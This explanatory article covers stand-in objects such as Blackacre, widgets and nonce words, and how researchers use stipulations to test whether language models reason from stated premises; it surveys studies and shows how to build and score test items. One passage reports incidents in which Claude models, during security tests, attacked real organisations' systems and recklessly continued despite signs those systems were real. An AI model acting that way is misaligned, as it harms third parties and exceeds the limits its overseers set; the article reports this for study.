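# Stand-in objects as a test of whether language models reason from stipulated properties

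## Widgets, Blackacre and invented words

A stand-in object is an object in a test problem that has only the properties the problem assigns to it. Researchers who evaluate language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use stand-in objects to test whether a model reasons from the description it is given or from information from its training data. They may invent an object and describe it, or give an ordinary object properties it does not really have. A statement that assigns such a property is called a stipulation, and it holds within the problem whether or not it is true in the world.

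People reasoned about stand-in objects long before computers existed. Lawyers have argued about imaginary land for centuries, and business teachers have long set prices for made-up goods.

### Blackacre and Whiteacre

Merriam-Webster defines *blackacre* as "a fictitious piece of real property" (land and whatever stands on it). Monica Youn (2015), a poet with a law degree who named a book after the term, compares it to "John Doe", the name lawyers give to a hypothetical or anonymous person. If a problem needs more plots of land, the second is usually called Whiteacre, the third Greenacre and the fourth Brownacre.

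The English judge Francis Buller, in *An introduction to the law relative to trials at nisi prius*, used the two names to explain what can happen to a right of way. The example appears in the fifth edition of his book, from 1790, and may be older. A owns Black Acre and C owns White Acre. A has a right of way over White Acre, which means he can legally cross C's land to reach his own. Then A buys White Acre. The right of way ends, because it was a right over somebody else's land and A now owns both plots. Later A transfers White Acre back to C without making an exception for the road. A can no longer claim the right to cross, because the old right ended with the purchase and he did not reserve a new one in the transfer.

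Each plot in this story has an owner, and a right of way runs over one plot. Buller gives no other facts, such as the county, crop or acreage, and a reader who asked whether the track was muddy would have misunderstood the kind of story this is.

Examination questions in property law still work like this. In a typical one, Adam owns Blackacre outright and conveys it to Bill for life and then to Charles, but if anyone drinks alcohol on the land before Charles's first-born son turns twenty-one, it goes to Dwight. Adam's only heir is his son Edward. The student must say what interest each of the five men has. Few landowners would write such a condition, but the student's task is to work out what follows from it, not to judge how likely it is.

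Jesse Dukeminier, who wrote a leading property textbook, traces this use of Blackacre and Whiteacre to a 1628 treatise by the English jurist Sir Edward Coke. Nobody knows why the plots are named after colours. One suggestion is that the colours stood for crops (black for peas and beans, white for corn and potatoes), and another is that they stood for rents, which were paid in produce or silver. If either is right, the names once carried a little information about the land.

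### The widget

Widgets stand in for goods as Blackacre stands in for land. Business teachers have long used the word as a generic name for a manufactured item, as Michael Quinion notes in World Wide Words' *Widget*. Suppose a firm makes widgets for $2 each, sells them for $5 each and pays $300 a month in rent. Each sale leaves $3 towards the rent, so the firm must sell 100 widgets a month to break even. A student can work this out without knowing what a widget is for. Another problem can stipulate that widgets are heavy, or even liquid.

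Law teachers use the word "widget" too. A Way with Words' *Etymology of Widget* includes a radio call in which a law student from Indianapolis described a class problem from the day before. The problem used "widget" and "gadget" as the names of two manufacturers with a contract between them.

The word "widget" seems to have begun as a joke. According to Grammarphobia's *Why an app is called a widget* (2021), the first citation in the Oxford English Dictionary comes from *Beggar on Horseback*, a 1924 Broadway play by George S. Kaufman and Marc Connelly. Its hero, a struggling young composer who may marry a rich industrialist's daughter, dreams that he is working for his father-in-law. He asks what business they are in and learns that it is widgets. The father-in-law believes he is the world's biggest manufacturer of "overhead and underground aerial widgets", a description that no object could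 fit. The joke, as Quinion explains, is that the composer never finds out what widgets are. Economics teachers dropped the satire but kept the idea that one can say a good deal about a business without knowing what it sells.

"Widget" has since picked up specific meanings. It can mean a small piece of software, such as a clock on a computer screen, or, in Britain, the plastic device that gives canned beer a creamy head. A student who reads that a firm sold 100 widgets easily ignores both meanings.

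### The wug test

The placeholder is mostly a convenience for lawyers and economists. Buller could have told his story about two real farms in Kent and reached the same result, though the real farms would have been somewhat distracting. Psychologists who study language had a stronger reason to invent things, because experiments with real words would not have answered their question.

The best-known case is Jean Berko's 1958 study *The Child's Learning of English Morphology*, which tested whether young children have rules for forming plurals and past tenses or have only memorised the forms they have heard. A child who knows that the plural of "witch" is "witches" may have applied a rule or memorised the word, so Berko made up words such as "gutch", whose plural, "gutches", the children could not have memorised.

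Berko therefore made up nonce words, pronounceable words that a person cannot have met before, so that no known meaning can help. She followed English rules for combining sounds and put the words on brightly coloured picture cards. One card showed a bird-like animal, and then two of them. The experimenter read out, "This is a wug. Now there is another one," and left the child to finish a sentence about the two. Berko gave the same items to twelve adults, all college graduates, and judged the children's answers against theirs.

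The children were between four and seven years old, and 91% of them said "wugs". Berko pointed out that a child who knew English only as a set of memorised words should have refused to answer, since nobody had told them the plural of "wug". The children did answer, though some first said the question was hard and thought about it. In an interview decades later, quoted in The American Scholar's *What Toddlers Know They Don’t Know About Plurals*, Berko (by then Berko Gleason) said the study had clearly shown "that young children do have rules".

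The items that children did worse on in Berko's test are at least as informative. The test included one real noun, "glass", and 91% of the children gave its plural correctly. Only 36% said "tasses" for "tass", an invented word that Berko modelled on "glass" and that takes the same ending. Another 62% confidently said "one tass, two tass". For "niz", 28% gave the correct plural. So most of these children could say "glasses" without having the rule that produces it, and a test made only of real words would have wrongly suggested that they had it.

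An invented word has no meaning of its own, but its resemblance to real words can still influence answers. Asked for the past tense of "gling", 75% of the adults said "glang" or "glung", on the pattern of "ring" and "cling", while nearly all the children who answered correctly said "glinged". This influence may be stronger in people who know more words.

### What a language model learns from text

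Berko's problem comes back in a harder form with language models, because they have read far more than any child has heard.

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next word, or piece of a word. Engineers train it on a huge amount of text from websites, books and other sources. At each point in the text, the model predicts the next word. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, so that the model would have given the actual next word a higher probability. After trillions of words, the predictions are very good.

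A language model can learn that ice floats without anyone entering it as a fact. People write about ice floating in drinks, on ponds and in polar seas, and seldom about it sinking, so a model that predicts text well has to treat floating as likely. This is a real-world association, meaning something a model has learned from its training text about what a thing is usually like. Models have these associations for practically everything people write about. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and answer questions, which builds on the associations without erasing them. People ordinarily want a model to have them, so that they can ask how to keep a drink cold without first explaining ice.

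A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Developers commonly train it on problems whose answers a computer can check, reinforcing the ways of working that lead to correct answers. The steps matter because the model predicts each word from the text so far, including what it has already written. If a problem stipulates that ice is denser than water, a reasoning model can write that down, work out what it implies for an ice cube in a glass, and check its draft answer against the stipulation. A model that answers immediately can't work through the problem in writing first. The extra steps don't guarantee a correct answer, though, because the same trained network produces both the steps and the answer, so an intermediate step can wrongly treat ice as floating just as easily as the final answer can.

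Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can draw a simple conclusion. The evaluator states that all whales are mammals and all mammals have lungs, then asks whether whales have lungs. The model replies that they do. As with "witches", the evaluator learns almost nothing from the correct answer, because the model would have given it without the first two statements. If the question comes from a published test, the training text may also have contained both the question and its answer, a difficulty Berko did not face.

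So the evaluator changes the words. All brolps are tarvens, and all tarvens have lungs; do brolps have lungs? No text about brolps exists for the model to have learned from, and apart from a lucky guess the only way to the answer runs through the two statements. (Berko's own "wug" would be a poor choice by now, since linguists have been writing about it for more than sixty years.)

### Invented objects and altered ones

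The brolp is an example of the first of two basic designs, in which the evaluator invents an object, assigns it some properties, and asks a question whose answer follows from those properties. Blackacre and the widget are similar, and so is the wug, although Berko was testing rules the children already knew rather than properties she had assigned. The aim is to remove real-world associations from the problem, as far as possible, and see whether the model still reaches the answer.

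In the second design, the evaluator keeps a familiar object but gives it a property contrary to its real one, so the object's usual associations remain and favor the wrong answer. For example, a problem might stipulate that ice sinks in water, then ask where an ice cube is ten seconds after someone drops it into a deep glass of water. The correct answer is "at the bottom". A model that replies "at the surface" has given the fallback answer, which is right for real ice but wrong under the stipulation.

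A failure means something different in each of these tests, so they aren't simply an easier and a harder version of the same one. When a model gets a question about brolps wrong, the evaluator often cannot tell whether it mixed up the invented words or never made the inference. A wrong answer about the ice cube is easier to interpret, because the evaluator knew the fallback answer beforehand and can count how often it appears. Even then, the model may have lost track of the stipulation, or it may have taken the stipulation for a mistake and answered about real ice, which is often the helpful thing to do when a person writes something false. Much of the work in building a test item goes into ruling out the second explanation.

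Success also means something different in each design. A model that handles brolps perfectly can reason from assigned properties when it has no other information about the object. It might still make mistakes about ice, where it has a great deal of other information. The reverse could also happen, since familiar words may be easier to keep apart over a long problem than a dozen invented ones. An evaluator who runs only one of the designs is therefore likely to get a one-sided view of the model's ability.

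Both designs test whether a model bases its answer on the properties the problem gives an object or on what the real thing is usually like.

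## What a stipulation changes and what it leaves in place

The simplest answer key, "reason only from what the problem states", works for some stand-in objects but not all. The question about the brolps' lungs can be answered from the two statements alone. But to conclude that the ice cube is at the bottom of the glass, a reader also has to know that sinking things move downwards, that the bottom of the glass stops them, and that ice does not melt away in ten seconds. The problem states none of this, so a reader who used only the stated facts would have to reply that the question has no answer.

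Don Quixote makes this mistake in a scene that the literary theorist Marie-Laure Ryan uses to introduce the problem in *Possible Worlds and Cognition*. He tells an innkeeper that he has no money, because he has never read of a knight errant who carried any. The innkeeper replies that the authors left money out because it was too obvious to mention.

The opposite rule, adding the stipulation to everything true in the real world and accepting whatever follows, is worse. Ice floats in the real world, which contradicts the stipulation, and in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, including any claim about where the cube is. An evaluator therefore needs a way to tell which real-world facts to drop and which to keep.

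### Truth in a story

Philosophers of fiction have worked on the same problem for decades, because readers also fill out a story with ordinary knowledge. Arthur Conan Doyle never mentions Sherlock Holmes's liver, but a reader who denied that Holmes had one would be wrong about the stories.

In *Truth in Fiction*, David Lewis (1978) explained this with possible worlds, meaning complete ways things could have been. In some possible worlds, somebody tells the Holmes stories as known fact. On Lewis's account, a claim is true in the stories if it is true in those worlds that differ least from ours. Holmes has ordinary human anatomy there, so he has a liver. Whether his liver is of average size remains open, because a world where it is and a world where it isn't can be equally close to ours.

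The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) gives the exact condition, which Lewis called Analysis 1. A sentence φ is true in a fiction F if, among the worlds where a narrator tells F as known fact, some world where φ is true differs less from the actual world, on balance, than every world where φ is not true. In a test item, the problem takes the place of the story. If the problem stipulates that ice sinks, the correct answer is the one that holds in the worlds most like ours in which ice sinks.

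Lewis noticed a problem with starting from the actual world. In "The Adventure of the Speckled Band", Holmes concludes that a snake reached its victim by climbing a bell-rope. Many readers identify the snake as a Russell's viper. But as Futility Closet's *Truth in Fiction* (2014) recounts, Russell's viper is not a constrictor and cannot make the movements needed to climb a rope. On Analysis 1, Holmes seems to have got the case wrong, though Doyle's readers did not take the story that way. Lewis therefore offered Analysis 2, which starts from what the author's community openly believed. On this analysis, Holmes was right because Doyle's readers knew of nothing that would stop the snake from climbing the rope.

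If an evaluator shares Doyle's mistaken belief about snakes and bases an answer key on it, a model that knows more zoology will lose marks for a correct answer. Analysis 2 has an awkward consequence too, since God would exist in any Victorian novel that takes no position on the matter, simply because Victorian society was openly religious. A test can mostly avoid choosing between the analyses by relying on facts that are both true and widely known, such as that glasses have bottoms.

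Ryan calls the general idea the principle of minimal departure. Readers imagine a fictional world as close as possible to the real one and make only the changes that the text requires. In an example from *Possible Worlds*, if a story mentions a winged horse, readers picture an ordinary horse with wings. The principle also applies to very strange stories. Ryan points out that when Gregor Samsa turns into an insect in Kafka's "The Metamorphosis", readers imagine him with six legs and expect him to be able to climb walls, but they don't conclude that insects in general can talk.

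Critics have objected that minimal departure fills a story with irrelevant facts. The city of Bordeaux, for instance, exists in the world of *Madame Bovary*, although Flaubert never mentions it. Ryan replies that the principle mostly works by ruling things out, such as a reading in which Charles Bovary has one leg. It doesn't determine which of the remaining facts are worth thinking about. She sorts inferences about a story into necessary, forbidden and permitted ones. The principle allows Emma Bovary's eyes to be blue or brown, so a reader may imagine either.

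### An anvil that weighs two grams

Ryan's sorting works for test problems too. If a problem stipulates that a certain anvil weighs two grams, then a toddler is strong enough to lift it, a five-gram coin outweighs it, and five hundred anvils like it would weigh a kilogram. The fallback answer to "Is a toddler strong enough to lift the anvil?" is no, which is right for almost any real anvil.

Most other things stay the same. The coin still weighs five grams, a kilogram is still a thousand grams, and blacksmiths still shape hot metal on anvils. The stipulation covers only this anvil, so the one in the next workshop is as heavy as before.

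The problem doesn't specify the anvil's owner or age, which rarely matter, or its size and material, which matter a good deal. Two grams of iron would make a cube a little over six millimetres across, so this could be an iron anvil small enough for a charm bracelet. It could also be an anvil of normal size made of some impossibly light material. A 50-kilogram iron anvil takes up a little over six litres, and that much air weighs more than seven grams, so a two-gram object of the same volume would float upward.

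If someone lets go of the anvil, the tiny one falls and the big one drifts up to the ceiling. The tiny one also differs from a real anvil in size, and the big one in material, and Lewis's "on balance" does not determine which difference is smaller. A model that answers "it floats upwards" may therefore have followed the stipulation more carefully than the person who wrote the answer key. The evaluator can avoid this problem by stating the anvil's size, or by asking a question that has the same answer for both anvils, such as whether the coin outweighs it.

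A reader given a stipulation must also decide how far to follow its consequences. The philosopher Stacie Friend, in *The Real Foundation of Fictional Worlds*, argues that readers assume everything true in reality is also true in the story, and give up particular facts only where the work excludes them. Her example is *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, in which intelligent mice built the Earth as a computer. If readers first had to work out what such a universe would really be like, they could hardly rely on ordinary psychology to explain why the hero is upset. In practice they drop some facts about planets and keep the psychology. A reader can treat the anvil in the same way, without revising the chemistry of iron. This is harder when a problem changes a physical law, because many other facts depend on it.

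The statements in a problem sometimes conflict. Doyle put Dr Watson's war wound in his shoulder in one story and in his leg in another. Lewis's *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"* (1983) suggests dividing an inconsistent story into consistent fragments and counting a claim as true in the story if it is true in at least one of them. Watson's wound is then in his shoulder and also in his leg, but he does not have two wounds. This is a reasonable way to read Doyle, but in a test item such a conflict supports two different answers to one question, so the evaluator should rewrite the item.

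### How people come to accept a stipulation

The Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria found people who did not do all this, though educated adults do it so easily that it can seem a basic part of reasoning. In the early 1930s he interviewed adults, many of them illiterate and unschooled, in villages and nomad camps in Uzbekistan and Kirghizia. Collective farms and machinery were changing these places quickly, and Luria writes in *The Making of Mind* that he hoped to trace how people's thinking changed as well.

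In one of his questions, he told people that every bear in the snowy far north is white and that Novaya Zemlya is there, then asked what colour its bears were. Many would not say "white". Language Log's *One question, two answers, three interpretations* reprints a paraphrase in which one man replied that he had seen only black bears. Another said he did not know, because he had never seen the bears there.

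Luria also told people that cotton grows well where it is hot and dry and that England is cold and wet, then asked whether cotton could grow in England. After some difficulty they answered correctly. But they may already have known what cotton needs, so their answers, like a model's correct answer about whales and lungs, are weak evidence that they reasoned from the premises.

A man who will not vouch for bears he has never seen is treating the first sentence as a stranger's report about a distant place, so his caution is reasonable. These adults' answers are therefore not evidence that they were unable to draw a simple inference. Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole later argued that schooling had more to do with the pattern than literacy did. At school, people get used to questions whose premises they are not supposed to check. A law school question about Bill and Charles's interests in Blackacre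 is an example from late in schooling.

Experiments with young children support this reading. In four experiments, the psychologists Maria Dias and Paul Harris gave four-, five- and six-year-olds syllogisms, which are short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. Some premises matched what the children knew, some concerned things they did not know, and some contradicted their experience. In a problem of the last kind, the experimenter might say that all cats bark and that Rex is a cat, then ask whether Rex barks.

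In the first experiment, the researchers presented problems either in ordinary speech or as part of a game with toys. The children were less accurate with ordinary speech, particularly when the premises contradicted what they knew. The toys might have helped by making the premises easier to take in, so the other three experiments separated the toys from the pretending and showed that it was the pretending that helped. *Reality or Fantasy*, a companion paper on three experiments, started from the hypothesis that visible toys would help and also found that the pretending mattered more.

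Other researchers got children with little or no schooling to reason well by asking them to think of the premises as facts about a distant planet. *Psychological Science* later published *Reasoning From Unfamiliar Premises*, a study of two groups of adults, one illiterate and unschooled and the other with limited schooling. With only a minimal prompt, both groups relied on their own experience, as Luria's villagers had. They kept to the premises better when the experimenters set the problems on a distant planet. So the adults could already make the inference, and what they had lacked was a sign that their experience did not count here. (Schooling does not remove the problem entirely, since educated adults still tend to accept a bad argument when they believe its conclusion.)

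People also differ in how much of the real world they keep. In an experiment Friend describes, Weisberg and Goodstein had participants read three stories, ranging from realistic to very unrealistic, and asked them whether various real facts irrelevant to the plots held in each. For the realistic story, participants accepted about three quarters of the mathematical and scientific facts. For the unrealistic stories, they accepted the mathematical facts just as often, but only about half of the scientific ones. Even for the least realistic story, they accepted more than a quarter of the social conventions, such as that picking one's nose is rude.

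These readers did not follow minimal departure strictly, or they would have accepted nearly all the facts. But they treated mathematics as hardest to change, followed by science and then manners, and an evaluator relies on roughly this order when writing an answer key.

Some stipulations are hard for people as well. In a study Friend also reports, Graesser and colleagues tested readers on chapters of Alan Lightman's novel *Einstein's Dreams*, in which time runs in a circle, runs backwards or stands still. Most readers could judge whether a statement was true in a chapter when it fitted ordinary time. When a statement depended on the altered time, only readers with literary training did better than chance.

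### Combining a stipulation with stored facts

*LLMs Struggle to Perform Counterfactual Reasoning with Parametric Knowledge* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) uses the question "If Paris were in Italy, which country would the Eiffel Tower be in?" to show why stipulations may be difficult for language models. The model has to set aside the fact that Paris is in France but keep the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Both facts come from its training, not from the question. Researchers call this a multi-hop question because answering it takes at least two linked facts.

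Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on questions about causes. Each prompt asked the model to assume that one event causes another and then asked whether some event causes some further event, yes or no. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. There were four conditions:

- The premise repeats something the model already knows. Excessive rain causes flooding; does it cause damage to infrastructure?
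- The premise adds something new. Excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables; does it improve his health?
- The premise contradicts what the model knows. Excessive rain causes deserts to expand; does it promote cactus growth?
- The premise is irrelevant. Fatty food causes heart attacks; does excessive rain lead to flooding?

The researchers compared asking the model for an immediate answer with asking it to think step by step. They also fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on 160 worked examples of this kind of question. The approximate accuracies for the step-by-step prompt and the fine-tuned model were as follows.

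| Premise | Step-by-step prompt | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats a known fact | above 95% | near 100% |
| Adds a new fact | 80% | 85% |
| Contradicts a known fact | 50% | 75% |
| Irrelevant | 75% | 90% |

With a contradictory premise, GPT-4o did no better than chance, even when it wrote out its reasoning. Its answers switched between the stored fact and the stated one. A model can fail by ignoring a premise or by applying it where it has no bearing. The irrelevant premises test for the second failure, which contradictory premises alone would miss.

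Some of the questions are open to the same complaint as the anvil. The intended answer about the cactus is presumably yes, because cacti grow in deserts. But the premise doesn't change the fact that too much water kills a cactus, so a model could accept the premise completely and still answer no. The prompt for an immediate answer also invited the model to "extrapolate beyond the given context", which doesn't make the task clearer. These flaws probably lowered the scores somewhat, but they can't easily explain the low scores entirely, since fine-tuning on a small number of examples raised accuracy on the contradictory premises by about 25 points.

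Fine-tuning lowered the accuracy of a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on questions with irrelevant premises. To find out why, Yamin and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on an invented set of linked facts until it could combine two of them with more than 99% accuracy. They then fine-tuned it on questions with false premises. The premise affected the first link in a third of the questions, the second link in another third, and neither link in the rest.

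The network soon did well when the premise was relevant but kept doing poorly when it was not. It had apparently learned the shortcut of letting the premise override its stored facts every time. A network that the researchers fine-tuned only on irrelevant premises scored almost perfectly, so the unfamiliar wording did not cause the poor results. Mixing false premises into the original training produced good results on both relevant and irrelevant premises, but the network then learned ordinary facts more slowly.

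GPT-4o is an old model by now, and it was not a reasoning model. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models on 220 open-ended questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. Much of the answer to such a question is undetermined, like the anvil's size, so another model scored the explanations as well as the conclusions. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 64.62 out of 100.

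Wang and colleagues then checked how many of the answers that scored below 60 had drifted from the premise. The share was 14.5% for GPT-5.5 and between 30% and 39% for the other five models. Missing causal steps were a more common fault in every model. The low scores therefore mostly reflect the difficulty of long chains of consequences, and only partly a tendency to drift from the stipulation.

### The stated fact and the stored one inside a model

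Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of neural networks, have tested what happens when a prompt contradicts a fact the model learned in training. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave two older models, GPT-2 and Pythia, prompts that redefined the iPhone as a Google product and then stopped just before the name of its developer. The fact learned in training would favour "Apple" as the next word, while the prompt's redefinition would favour "Google".

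A model of this kind passes the text through a series of layers, and each layer adjusts the scores of the possible next words. Much of the relevant adjustment comes from attention heads, small components that carry information from earlier words to the current position. The researchers measured how individual heads changed the scores of the two names. Many heads picked up "Google" from the earlier sentence and raised its score. A few heads in the later layers also attended to "Google" but lowered its score. When "Apple" scored higher, it was largely because these heads had lowered the score of "Google", and less because anything had raised the score of "Apple". The researchers could often change which name scored higher by changing how strongly a few of the heads attended to the stated name.

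The prompt in these experiments already contains the word "Google", so a model can follow the stipulation just by copying. The Eiffel Tower prompt contains "Italy", but the model has no reason to use it until it retrieves the link between the tower and Paris. The cactus prompt contains no answer to copy. A model could be good at putting a stated fact ahead of what it learned in training and still be bad at working out what follows from that fact. These experiments don't show that the same few attention heads would determine the answer in today's much larger models, which can also restate the stipulation and check an answer against it.

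### When distrust makes sense

Some of these failures may be good sense. A person who writes that Paris is in Italy has usually made a mistake, and a helpful assistant would point it out. Models also read web pages and emails by strangers, a few of whom want to mislead them. A model that discarded what it had learned whenever a sentence contradicted it would be easy to fool.

An assertion is a claim about how things actually are, so anyone who accepts a false one ends up with a false belief. That is a good reason to distrust false assertions, but it does not apply to stipulations. Somebody who works out where the Eiffel Tower would be if Paris were in Italy does not come to believe anything false about Paris, because the conclusion holds only within the problem.

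The same sentence can be fiction or non-fiction, and most philosophers who discuss the difference no longer look for it in the words themselves. According to Lewis, a storyteller pretends to pass on known facts, and the audience plays along. In 1980 the journalist Janet Cooke published "Jimmy's World", a largely invented story, in the *Washington Post*. It won a Pulitzer Prize, which she later returned. The story would have deceived nobody if she had presented it as a short story, but she presented it as fact.

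A fair test therefore has to make clear that a false statement is a stipulation. Yamin and colleagues began their prompts with "Assume that", so distrust of the premise is a poor explanation for GPT-4o's answers. It is a better explanation when a prompt just states that ice sinks and asks where the cube is. A model can also answer under both readings by replying that real ice floats, but that the cube would be at the bottom if ice sank.

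Another difference is that enough contrary evidence should lead us to give up an assertion, but evidence cannot refute a stipulation. For example, nobody can refute the stipulation that ice sinks by pointing at a glass of iced water. This difference matters most when a made-up scenario is combined with an assertion about a model's real surroundings.

In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops Claude, published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. Each prompt set up a fictional scenario and stated that the model had no internet access. The models were right to go along with the scenario, which was a stipulation, but the statement about internet access was an assertion, and it was false because of a mistake in setting up the tests.

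Anthropic first said, in July, that the models had apparently attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of the simulation. In September, it judged the models more harshly. One model, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. Researchers later showed separate copies of the model the outputs it had received, one at a time and without the context. The copies judged 79% of these outputs to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs in about 1% of its actions.

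Misplaced trust in the prompt is only part of the explanation. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the system was real, the model more often acknowledged that it might be, but was about as likely to continue. It gave up its original route only after they added a line stating outright that it was dealing with the live internet. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it anyway.

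An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet it could reach was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It later realised its mistake and stopped, but in most of the reruns it carried on.

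## How a test item is built and scored

The questions about the cactus and the anvil were poor test items because a careful reader could defend more than one answer. An evaluator can avoid most of this ambiguity by always writing the rule first, then the stipulation, the names and the answer key, and finally checking that the fallback answer is wrong.

### Building the item

The rule should work for any object. For example, staff at a parcel depot might put a green sticker on anything lighter than 5 kilograms, a yellow one on anything from 5 to 50 kilograms, and a red one on anything heavier. The colour depends only on weight, so nobody has to work out how large a very light object would be, which was the difficulty with the two-gram anvil. Three colours are better than two because a wrong answer can then differ from the fallback answer.

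The evaluator then writes the stipulation, "For this problem, suppose that every piano weighs 2 kilograms," and the question, "Lena brings a piano to the depot. What colour is its sticker?"

A single item about a piano is a very small test, so the evaluator turns it into a template and replaces "piano" with many other objects. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a logic test built this way, with 20 words for each of three kinds of content: common sense, contrary to common sense, and nonsense. The familiar objects need properties that nearly everyone agrees on. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, checked this by asking people to rate how plausible their statements were. They also wrote new problems, since a model might recognise a published one from its training.

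The answer key for the piano is easy to work out, because 2 is less than 5 and the sticker is green. For longer problems, a program should work out the key. Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, built conversations that introduce facts about invented objects one at a time. After each fact, an algorithm determines whether the conclusion holds, fails or remains open. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, instead had a model draft answer keys from source texts, then had two models check 20 questions from each of four sources. Both checkers supported the key on 18 of the 20 questions about an invented vocabulary, but on only 13 of the 20 about contracts and 3 of the 20 about the jargon of Reddit communities. A wrong key causes correct answers to be scored as errors, so Wu and Xiao treat their Reddit results as exploratory.

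When building a test item, it's easy to forget to check that the fallback answer, the one a model would give by ignoring the altered rule, is wrong. In *Absurd World*, Albright, Muktadir and colleagues (2026) gave models the commentary of a soccer shoot-out, with five shots for each team, and asked who won. Under one altered rule, a team scores by missing the net. A model that still counts hits will name the wrong winner unless the game is a draw, in which case its answer will be correct because teams with equal hits also have equal misses. Each shot was as likely to hit as to miss, so about a quarter of these games should be draws (252 in 1,024). Under another altered rule, teams earn ice cream instead of points. This never changes the winner, so these games can show whether odd wording confuses a model but not whether the model is relying on the ordinary rules of soccer.

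When the learned answer is sometimes also the correct one, reliance on old knowledge can look like guessing. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, trained a small network in which one ordering of items was very common, then gave it prompts with a different ordering. When the prompt reversed the usual ordering and the network answered without intermediate steps, it mostly scored below chance, a clear sign that it was using the ordering it had learned. When the prompt shuffled the ordering, the learned answer was right half the time, and the network mostly scored close to chance.

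The evaluator should also confirm that the model has a fallback answer by removing the stipulation and asking again. Wu and Xiao did this with 1,244 items that give a word a new meaning. GPT-5.6-terra and GPT-6-astra used the ordinary meaning about 98% of the time when the new one was removed, and followed the new meaning on 95.0% and 99.8% of the items, respectively, when it was included. An item as short as the piano question would therefore probably be too easy for the best current models, and a test for them needs more steps between the stipulation and the answer.

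### Four versions of the piano

The evaluator now writes the item in four matched versions. The sticker rule and the question stay the same throughout.

| Version | Stipulation | Correct answer | Fallback answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar object, usual property | Every piano weighs 200 kilograms | Red | Red |
| Familiar object, contrary property | Every piano weighs 2 kilograms | Green | Red |
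| Nonce word, contrary property | Every dorvel weighs 2 kilograms | Green | None |
| Bare letter, contrary property | Every X weighs 2 kilograms | Green | None |

The two piano versions differ only in the stated weight. If a model does better when pianos weigh 200 kilograms, it is probably relying on the usual weight of pianos. But the correct colour also changes with the weight, so the better result could instead come from a tendency to pick red. The evaluator can separate these explanations by rotating the colours and including light objects with heavy stipulated weights, such as a 200-kilogram feather.

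The 2-kilogram piano and the 2-kilogram dorvel have the same weight and the same answer, so any difference in accuracy comes from the name. A model that does worse on the piano is probably being misled by what it knows about pianos. Comparing the dorvel with X then gives an idea of how much trouble an invented word causes just by being strange, since neither has a known weight. (A letter isn't completely blank either. X often stands for an unknown number, and A is an English word.)

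Sadhu and colleagues generate nonce words, such as "Kitylu" and "Deraw", with a program that learns which letters tend to follow one another in different parts of a word. They then filter out real English words, repeated characters and unpronounceable strings of consonants. A person should still check the list, because a word like "plummock" could pass these filters but suggest something heavy by sounding like "plummet".

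### Counting the answers

Three formulas cover most of the scoring:

- Accuracy = correct answers ÷ all answers, calculated separately for each version.
- Content effect = accuracy with the usual property − accuracy with the contrary property.
- Fallback rate = answers that match the real object ÷ all answers, in the version with a familiar object and a contrary property.

(For numerical answers, a slope can replace the fallback rate.)

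The next table uses invented counts to show how two models might answer 100 questions in each version, with a different object in every question. In the rows for nonce words and letters, "real-object" counts the answers that would have been right for the familiar object in the matched question, which shows how often that answer comes up by chance.

| Version (invented counts) | Model A: correct | Model A: real-object | Model A: other | Model B: correct | Model B: real-object | Model B: other |
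|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual property | 96 | same as correct | 4 | 72 | same as correct | 28 |
| Contrary property | 70 | 27 | 3 | 70 | 15 | 15 |
| Nonce word | 91 | 5 | 4 | 71 | 14 | 15 |
| Bare letter | 93 | 4 | 3 | 74 | 13 | 13 |

With the contrary property, both models have an accuracy of 70%, but Model A has a fallback rate of 27% and Model B a rate of 15%. Counting only correct answers in that version would miss this difference. Of Model A's 30 errors, 27 are fallback answers. Model B's errors are split equally between the two wrong colours, as they would be if it were picking between them at random.

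The results with nonce words support this reading. Model A gives the real-object answer 5 times when the object is invented and 27 times when it is familiar, so the familiar object accounts for about 22 of the 27. For Model B, the difference is one answer. The content effects are 96 − 70 = 26 points for Model A and 72 − 70 = 2 points for Model B.

Model A can sort objects by weight but often doesn't keep to the stipulation, and it will mostly go wrong where a text contradicts ordinary facts. Model B is unreliable with the sticker rule whatever the object is. Training on contrary stipulations might help Model A, but Model B needs training on the rule itself.

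The content effect alone would have separated these two models, but it can't always replace the fallback rate. A third model could score 96 and 70 like Model A, with 30 errors made up of 15 reds and 15 yellows. It would have the same content effect, but contrary statements would seem to confuse it without making it favour the real object's colour.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) scored answers this way in a test with pictures, where an altered image, such as a rabbit with four ears, replaces the stipulation. Across 16 models, average accuracy was 91.6% on normal pictures and 49.5% on altered ones. On the altered pictures, 39.1% of answers gave the normal count and 11.4% gave another wrong number, so 77% of the errors were fallback answers. People scored 98.9% on the normal pictures and 97.5% on the altered ones, so the altered pictures were barely harder to read.

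Some researchers report only the share of errors that match the real object, which is larger than the fallback rate, the share of all answers that match it. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), models counted the legs of animals with one extra leg, and 94.14% of their wrong answers matched the normal animal. Accuracy was 2.12%, so the fallback rate was about 92%. The two figures are close because nearly every answer was wrong. Model A was wrong less often, and its figures are 90% and 27%.

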